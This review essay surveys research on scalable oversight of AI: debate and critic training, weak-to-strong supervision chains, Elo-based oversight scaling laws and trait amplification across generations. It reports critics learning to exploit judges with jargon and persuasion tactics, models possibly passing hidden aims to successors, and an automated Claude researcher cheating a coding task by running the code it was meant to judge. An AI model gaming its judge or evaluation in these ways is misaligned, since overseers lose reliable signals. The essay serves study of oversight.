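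Another DeepMind experiment suggests that the judge limits even an honest critic. Kenton and colleagues froze the generator and trained the critic with true labels. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when it was rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge rarely changed its vote.

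### Whether the critic needs training

A developer could save much of the expense by training the generator against an ordinary critic. Gould and colleagues (2026), at the research group Arcadia Alignment, tested this using best-of-$n$ selection as a cheaper substitute for reinforcement learning. For each problem, they collected 50 solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker Qwen model scored every solution-critique pair. They imitated a trained critic by choosing the critiques that lowered the score most, and a trained generator by choosing the solutions that scored best against those critiques.

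With all the scores in hand, they could calculate the effect of different amounts of selection without generating anything more. If solutions are ranked from 1 (worst) to $N$ (best), best-of-$n$ selection picks the one ranked $k$ with probability

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2% chance of selection when $n=1$ and an 18% chance when $n=10$.

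On programming problems, selecting solutions with the judge alone raised the solutions' scores but lowered their accuracy. Adding an unselected critique reversed the drop in accuracy. Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference on programming problems, visual puzzles or formal proofs. A reply from the generator helped on the programming problems and puzzles but hurt on the proofs, where giving the generator more room to think worked better.

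This seems to contradict Kenton and colleagues, whose preliminary runs with frozen critics did no better than the judge alone. The amount of optimisation may explain the difference. Best-of-10 selection moves the generator a KL divergence of only about 1.4 from its starting point, whereas the generators in Wolf and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs passed 200. A frozen critic may be good enough for a generator that has hardly changed, then fail once the generator learns what the critic overlooks. Selection within one problem also can't find a trick that works on all problems, such as impersonating the judge.

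Gould and colleagues call their result on training the critic inconclusive. They used 28 problems in the main analysis, and their estimates became noisier as they applied stronger selection. Their critics also could not reason privately, so they often raised several false objections before finding a real error, which may have made the judge doubt that the error was real.

### Debate over parts of an argument

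A single critique works best when the error is in one place that the critic can find. In longer forms of debate, the debaters split a claim into subclaims and continue with one of them until the judge can check it directly. This allows obfuscated arguments, in which, as *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) explains, a debater can split a claim so that exactly one subclaim is wrong and neither side can work out which.

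The paper's solution replaces the critic with an estimator, which gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The other debater, the prover, then picks a subclaim to continue with, ideally the one where the estimate is most mistaken. If one subclaim in 100 is false and nobody can find it, the estimator can give each a probability of 99%. These estimates are well calibrated and still imply that something in the argument is wrong. But an honest prover then has to build arguments that hold up despite such small doubts.

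In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models to play this game. Both roles started as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and the questions were about passages several thousand words long. Stronger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, decided whether the final subclaims were true. For a subclaim with truth value $y$ (0 or 1) and an estimate $p$, the estimator lost $(y-p)^2$. An estimator that always answers 0.5 loses 0.25 whether or not the subclaim is true.

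Neither role learned much. The estimator's losses fluctuated without clearly improving, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and its KL divergence from the original model barely changed. In a sample debate from a 3B version, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they came from, and the estimates stayed near 0.5. An 8B version showed the same pattern after 120 training steps, which took four days.

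Guan and Hou conclude that there is a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and what agents can learn through training. They write that agents exploited the estimator or settled into uninformative play. The flat KL divergence is better evidence of uninformative play, since a prover that barely changed hadn't learned to exploit anything. Their listed limitations include small models, shallow debates and noisy rewards, and they didn't measure obfuscation, the problem the protocol is meant to solve. The experiment shows that the game is hard to start learning, but leaves open what would happen once both sides could play it.

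*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) makes the theory more precise with a protocol in which honesty is each player's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the opponent does. The paper also proves that no protocol can find flawed subclaims much more efficiently than this one if it can only ask for human judgements. A better protocol would have to assume something about how those judgements work.

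### When a weak judge benefits

In every form of debate, the judge has to make good use of the arguments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this without training any model. A strong model solved a problem and argued for its answer, and in the debate condition a second copy, the critic, could agree or disagree. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong answers.

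| Task | Debater | Judge | Change in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Visual puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Visual puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without testing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but before starting a training run, a developer could measure how much better the critic is than the judge and whether the judge checks objections.

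Where debate helped, it mostly helped the judge reject wrong answers. The judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of them and rejected about as many right answers as before. This is a useful improvement, because Egashira and colleagues found that accepting wrong answers does more damage in training than rejecting right ones. But the critic in Elasky and colleagues' study chose its own side and wasn't rewarded for winning, so it had no incentive to attack right answers.

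Human judges may gain more from debate than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements on obscure scientific topics before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group that questioned a single AI adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its gain may be a return towards that level.

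Debate had mixed effects on AI judges in the same study. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered Gemma-3-4B's from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Larger panels of AI judges were no more accurate.

People can also be swayed by the tactics that the DeepMind critic learned. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to name the culprit in a detective story after reading a debate between two AI systems. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, fallacies, extra length or a strong opening claim. On average, these tactics shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. Liu and colleagues had kept only the versions of these tactics that swayed at least one AI judge, so tactics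 that weren't selected this way would probably have a smaller average effect. Training a critic also selects for tactics that succeed.

### Why the experiments disagree

Small models are a plausible reason for Guan and Hou's failure, but size can't explain all the differences. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8B Llama model to debate questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, while training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent brought no such improvement. Their debaters had an easier task, because they could give the judge new evidence by quoting the story. They were also first trained on transcripts of earlier debates, so they already knew how to debate.

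Speaking last helps the critic because it can tailor its attack to a finished solution. Yet the critic spoke last in both DeepMind's main experiment and Wells and colleagues' experiment, and only Wells and colleagues' judge deteriorated early. Letting the generator reply made no difference with DeepMind's standard judge. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, where both sides spoke simultaneously, removing the replies didn't change the judge's performance either.

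The length limit has more direct support, because the same DeepMind team saw its critic take over without one. Wells and colleagues allowed up to 768 tokens per turn, several times DeepMind's limit. Kenton and colleagues emphasise saturation. The problems they used left the generator a good deal to learn, while Wells and colleagues' generator could already solve most of its problems when its reasoning wasn't tightly limited. There is reason to expect saturation to matter, because the critic can earn little reward honestly when the generator gives few wrong answers. Nobody has varied the length limit and the difficulty of the problems separately, so we can't say how much each contributed.

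Other designs change how the critic is rewarded or how the judge is trained. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic names one requirement that an answer probably fails, and an outside validator checks whether it does. The critic therefore gets no reward for inventing a fault, but the method needs a validator that can check the claim. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) retrains the judge to distinguish the generator's answers from reference answers. It sometimes pauses this training so that the judge doesn't become too strong for the generator to learn from.

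In the DeepMind, Wells and Arnesen experiments, the judge stayed fixed while the debaters trained. These experiments test one part of iterated training, whether a critic can keep a given judge useful as the generator improves. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect each generation of AI systems to judge the training of the next, which would make the debate-trained model a natural candidate for the next judge. That model has learned more mathematics, but it has also spent about half its training learning to persuade a judge. A swap test, with Flash Lite as the early judge and the debate-trained model as the late one, would show which trains a new generator better.

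## Passing oversight up a chain of stronger models

A developer who can't judge a very strong model directly could start by aligning a model only slightly more capable than people, then have it supervise a stronger one. Repeating this step is called bootstrapping, and it produces a chain in which each supervised model supervises the next. Most of the loops so far retrained models of one size, so a later judge could know more than an earlier one only if it had learned more from that retraining. In a chain, each new model also has what it learned from its own, larger pretraining.

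### Small steps on chess puzzles

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested bootstrapping in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using small models in place of human supervisors. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about 10 million times as much compute as the smallest.

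The student could have learned to copy its supervisor's mistakes, but it almost always outperformed the supervisor. Burns and colleagues think this happens because pretraining has already taught the student most of what the task requires, so the labels only have to show it which task to do. They measure success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

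The ceiling is the score of the same large model after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 50%, the student scores 60% and the ceiling is 70%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. When trained as a reward model for ChatGPT, it usually recovered only about a tenth. On the third task, finding the best first move in a chess puzzle, students recovered more than 40% of the gap when the supervisor was only a little smaller than the student, but almost nothing when the supervisor was one of the smallest models.

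Because of this pattern, Burns and colleagues tried replacing one large jump with several small ones. They put two models of intermediate size between the first supervisor and the final student, and trained each model on the labels of the one before. The final student solved more puzzles than after a single jump, and the largest students gained the most. Accuracy kept rising as students got larger, whereas with single jumps it had levelled off.

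In preliminary tests, the chain helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all with reward models. Burns and colleagues had some reason to expect this, because a wider gap between supervisor and student had not reduced the share recovered on those tasks. The reward-model result is the most discouraging of the three for oversight, because only there was the student learning to judge. They concluded that simple bootstrapping "will not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors". They also warned that their setup may be too easy, because the pretraining text included examples of people performing such tasks well, and there may be no comparable examples of superhuman work.

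### Later tests of intermediate supervisors

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) also used chess puzzles, with a chain of Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. It added a filter, a small network that uses the supervisor's internal activations at the end of an answer to estimate the chance that the answer is right. The student trains only on the answers with the highest estimates. The table shows how many test puzzles the final 14B model solved.

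| Supervision of the 14B model | Random labels | Filtered labels |
|---|---|---|
| One jump from the 0.6B model | 38.1% | 44.1% |
| One jump from the 8B model | – | 46.1% |
| Chain from the 0.6B model | 39.1% | 48.2% |

The chain beat a single jump by 1 point without the filter and by 4.1 points with it, although a single jump from the 8B model achieved about half of that gain. The filtered chain led a single jump by 1.5 points for the 4B student and 2.1 for the 8B student, so its lead grew along the chain. Uzunoğlu and colleagues describe these gains as compounding, but three figures from one task are weak evidence for a trend.

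The filter also brings ground truth into the chain, because it learns from puzzles with known solutions. Filters trained on one set of questions worked on other sets in the same format, so the labels don't have to come from the task itself. The filters became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

The filtered chain even beat training on the same number of correct labels, which gave 40.0%. Most of this advantage came from the choice of puzzles. Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the puzzles that the filter had chosen for the single jump but replaced the 0.6B model's moves with the official solutions. The 14B model then scored 43.6%, close to the 44.1% it had reached with the 0.6B model's moves.

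Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, found no benefit from chains in mathematics. The student wrote its own solutions, and the supervisor scored each word fragment by how much more likely the supervisor was than the student to write it. Only the smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, learned from an answer key. Each larger supervisor was the best version of the previous student. The table shows peak accuracy on test questions from GSM8K and MATH.

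| Student | One jump from the 0.5B model | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 61.4% | 60.4% |
| 7B | 72.7% | 70.0% to 71.3% |
| 14B | 77.7% | 76.8% |

A full chain with a different reward also scored 0.5 to 1 point lower than a single jump at each of these sizes. Any one difference this small could be chance, but all of them favor the single jump. Direct reinforcement learning with the answer key brought the 14B model to about 87%, far above either method.

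The intermediate supervisors taught less well than their scores suggested. The 1.5B model in the chain scored 53.0%, compared with 39.8% for the 0.5B model, yet it produced a slightly worse 3B student. Bao and colleagues fitted a formula to all their runs that captures this. If $G_T$ and $N_T$ are the supervisor's accuracy and size, and $N_S$ is the student's size, then for a supervisor no larger than its student

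$$1-G_{\text{peak}}\;\propto\;N_S^{-0.30}\,N_T^{\,0.27}\,(1-G_T)^{0.95}$$

The left-hand side is the student's error rate at its peak. Replacing the 0.5B supervisor with the 1.5B one cuts the supervisor's error rate from 60.2% to 47.0%, which lowers the student's predicted error by 21%. But the new supervisor is three times as large, which raises the predicted error by about 35%. The net prediction is 6% more error, and the 3B student made about 3% more.

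Bao and colleagues suggest that a higher-scoring supervisor helps only if it has abilities that the student lacks. In a chain, everything from the answer key passed through the 0.5B model first, and each further copy may lose some of it. In a separate comparison, the lower-scoring supervisor produced the better student. A 3B supervisor that had stopped partway through reinforcement learning scored 66.0%, and a 1.5B supervisor that had finished scored 63.6%. The 7B student reached 73.8% with the first and 77.5% with the second. Under the formula, this difference is due to size, but the smaller supervisor had also spent longer learning from correct answers, which could matter more.

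Bao and colleagues' result is fairly consistent with the 2023 chess result, although they call it a reversal. Burns and colleagues saw clear gains from a chain only on chess, where a single large jump had recovered very little. In Bao and colleagues' experiments, the single jump already worked: a supervisor with 39.8% accuracy produced students far better than itself, and larger students did better still. A chain seems to help when the direct jump is too wide for the student to learn from, but otherwise each extra link mainly adds a risk of losing information.

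### Mistakes the first supervisor can't see

These accuracy figures don't measure whether the original supervisor could notice the remaining mistakes. In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied this by training Mistral-7B towards two conflicting aims. They used small models to teach it to prefer harmless answers and a second dataset to teach it to prefer helpful ones. Mistral then made some mistakes about harmlessness that it didn't make when trained for harmlessness alone.

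Yang and colleagues define a "deception score" as the share of new mistakes caused by the second aim that fall on cases a strong model can judge confidently but the weak supervisor can't. The score grew as the student became more capable relative to its supervisor. An intermediate supervisor consistently lowered the score and improved accuracy, but much of the problem remained. Training only on labels that were correct and confident did not help, so a filter that raises accuracy may leave these mistakes in place.

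The word "deception" is too strong, because the score measures where mistakes occur and can't show that a model intended to mislead anyone. A more capable student also knows more that its supervisor doesn't, which by itself raises the score. Yang and colleagues reply that the score rose faster than this effect would explain. Whatever the cause, a person at the bottom of a chain would struggle to catch these mistakes.

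Weak labels can also damage abilities that the student already had. In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) had a small model, Falcon-7B, answer questions in the voice of a pirate. It adopted the voice but named the wrong actor as the star of a film. Before training on such answers, GPT-3.5 could easily list words that rhyme with "instruct". Afterward, its reply offered help in pirate style but gave no rhymes. Somerstep and colleagues found that the weak model's accuracy limited the strong model's, because the strong model learned to copy its mistakes.

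Their alternative is to have the strong model rewrite the labels before it trains on them. Given several pirate answers as examples in its prompt, GPT-3.5 kept the voice and named the right actor. However, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) prove in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* that training on either the original or the rewritten labels can leave an error that no amount of data removes. The proof assumes that aligning a strong model changes only how often it draws on abilities it already has. Under this assumption, the strong model before alignment and the weak labels are both biased, and a mixture of two biased sources is generally biased too. Other theories make different assumptions and conclude that training on weak labels can succeed.

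### How many steps a chain should have

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat each link as a game between an overseer and a stronger model that tries to get past it. As in chess, both sides have Elo ratings. If the overseer's rating is $G$ and the other model's is $H$, oversight succeeds with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(H-G)/400}}$$

An overseer has a 50% chance of success against a model with an equal rating, and a 91% chance if its own rating is 400 points higher. The ratings are specific to one oversight task, and each rises linearly with a model's general ability. When a step succeeds, the model that was just overseen becomes the trusted overseer of the next model. The chain works only if every step succeeds, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for each step.

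Suppose both ratings rise by one point for each point of general ability. Let $\Delta$ be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final model, and let $D$ be the final model's rating minus the first overseer's. With $n$ equal steps, every step has the same difference in ratings, and the chain succeeds with probability

$$P_n=\left(1+10^{\,(D-\Delta+\Delta/n)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

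The table compares two cases. In the first, the ability gap is 400 and the overseer trails by 400 rating points. In the second, the ability gap is 1,000 and the ratings are level.

| Steps | Overseer trails by 400, ability gap 400 | Ratings level, ability gap 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 90% |
| 3 | 3% | 94% |
| 6 | Under 1% | 95% |
| 20 | Under 1% | 92% |

The chain does harm in the first case and helps a great deal in the second because of $D-\Delta$, the difference in ratings when the overseer and the other model have equal general ability. In the first case this difference is zero, so even a tiny step succeeds less than half the time, and every extra step adds another roughly even chance of failure. In the second case the overseer leads an equally able opponent by 1,000 points, so it is still likely to beat somewhat stronger ones. Under this model, a chain helps only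 if the overseer has a clear advantage over a model as capable as itself.

The best number of steps in the second case follows from a short calculation. When every step is very likely to succeed, the chance that the chain fails is roughly $n$ times the chance that one step fails, which is proportional to

$$n\cdot 10^{\Delta/(400n)}$$

This is smallest at $n=\Delta\ln(10)/400$, or about 5.8 steps for a gap of 1,000 points. Using fewer steps makes each one too hard, while using more adds chances to fail without making each step much easier.

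Engels and colleagues estimated the ratings for debate by having existing language models play against each other. Two debaters argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge, who was the overseer, chose between them. For general ability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the judges' ratings rose with general ability while the debaters' stayed flat, which is the pattern that should favour a chain. Yet at an ability gap of 400 points, the predicted chance of success was only 51.7% even with the best number of steps. A developer could hardly rely on such a chain, since a judge choosing at random would win 50% of its debates.

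The product formula also assumes that each overseer performs as well as its general ability would predict, whatever happened at earlier steps. In the 1,000-point example, each of the six steps succeeds 99.2% of the time. If the five overseers produced by the chain succeeded only 95% of the time, the chain's overall success rate would fall from 95% to 77%. Bao and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to expect such a loss, since their intermediate models taught less well than their scores would predict. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors grow or shrink.

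The assumption of fixed slopes matters just as much. If the overseer's rating rises by only half a point for each point of general ability, the six-step chain succeeds 80% of the time. If it doesn't rise at all, the chain succeeds 29% of the time, worse than the 50% from a single step. The real slope can vary even within debate, where judges improved with general ability on three sets of questions but hardly at all on a fourth.

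The forecast also assumes that neither rating levels off, although Engels and colleagues' own model of skill includes a plateau at high ability. Their debaters followed instructions but were not trained to debate. In the experiments on debate training, critics trained against a judge learned to exploit it, so a rating based on untrained debaters may overstate the overseer's skill.

### Habits that pass from one generation to the next

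Even if every step of a chain looks successful, the models could pass on values or habits that nobody is testing for. When models supply the feedback, people see less of the training data and have fewer chances to notice a flaw. A flawed judge may also prefer answers that share its flaw, which could strengthen the flaw in the next model. In the worst case, a model with hidden aims could shape its successors while serving as their judge or critic.

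*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a trait grows stronger when each model is trained on its predecessor's outputs. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) The researchers studied seven traits, including sycophancy, contempt for humanity, superstitious optimism about luck, and a tendency to give harmful advice. They first fine-tuned a model on examples of one trait. That model wrote answers to requests for personal advice, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on those answers. The new model wrote the next training set, and so on.

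GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers for the trait on a scale from 1 to 100. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if its score at the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points higher than in the first model with the trait. In most runs the trait faded or stayed about the same. With enough training examples, one trait lasted for 20 cycles without growing.

The exceptions were sensitive to small changes. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples, but with 26 it nearly vanished by the sixth cycle. Roe and colleagues repeated some of the runs in which a trait had grown, changing only the random numbers used after the first model. Sycophancy grew again in five of ten repeats and superstitious optimism in none of ten. When they also retrained the first model, neither grew in any repeat. They ran a similar experiment in which base models wrote free-form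 documents, to imitate how AI-generated text enters pretraining data. Traits grew in 12 of 270 trials. When a trait grew, coherence usually fell, and in one run the answers became little more than lucky emojis.

In the DPO version, each round continued from the previous weights, and the training pairs treated the latest model's answer as better than the original model's. Traits, by contrast with the earlier result, grew across a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme, while the answers often stayed coherent. The sentences got shorter, but a developer might not see that as a warning.

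A simple calculation shows why copying and preference training differ. Suppose 20% of a model's answers show a trait. A model that copies those answers perfectly will also show it 20% of the time, and imperfect copying tends to reduce that share. But if each round of preference training doubles the odds of the trait, the share rises from 20% to 33%, 50%, 67% and then 80%. Restarting each round from the original model prevents this buildup, because each doubling then starts from the same share.

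Roe and colleagues found that restarting removed the growth in nearly every setting. The exception was a constant learning rate with a large dataset, where the trait stopped growing after the second cycle. Wolf and colleagues had also found that restarting the generator from the original model was the most robust choice in iterated RLHF. In a chain of ever larger models, each student similarly starts from its own pretraining, which may limit how far a habit can build up.

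These results are reassuring about plain imitation but less so about loops with a judge. The imitation experiments did not select answers for the trait, and the DPO experiments always treated the newer answer as the preferred one, whatever it contained. Neither setup tests a judge that prefers answers with its own flaw. Hahm and colleagues' keyword experiment came closer to testing this. The judge's comparisons kept rewarding the bias, so it grew quickly even though the generator restarted every round.

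The experiments were also small. Roe and colleagues tested each trait with 12 questions, used modest datasets and studied only Qwen3 and Llama 3 models. They knew what to ask because they had planted the traits themselves. They cite earlier work in which one model passed a belief to another through training data that never mentioned it. A developer who didn't know about such a belief would have no reason to test for it.

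### Models that improve the supervision method

AI systems can also work on the method of supervision instead of serving as a link in the chain. In Anthropic's trial of automated researchers, published in April 2026, copies of Claude worked on the problem that Burns and colleagues had posed. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters supervised a Qwen student with 4 billion, and the goal was to recover as much of the performance gap as possible.

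Two human researchers spent seven days on the four most promising existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a dataset of chat tasks. After five more days and 800 hours of combined work, the copies of Claude had recovered 97% of the gap, at a cost of about $18,000. The copies made much less progress when they all began from the same starting point, because they soon settled on similar ideas.

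The 97% comes from the dataset the copies had been improving their score on, so it probably overstates how well the method works in general. On tasks the copies had not worked on, their best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made the student worse at coding. One copy also found a way to cheat on a coding task by running the code it was supposed to judge and reading off the answer.

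Anthropic hopes that better supervision methods could help train automated researchers to judge vaguer work, such as how to plan a research project. Those researchers could then improve the supervision methods further, and the cycle could repeat. In the first test at larger scale, Anthropic used the best method to train Claude Sonnet 4 and found no statistically significant improvement, though it tried only one idea and scored it in a simple way.
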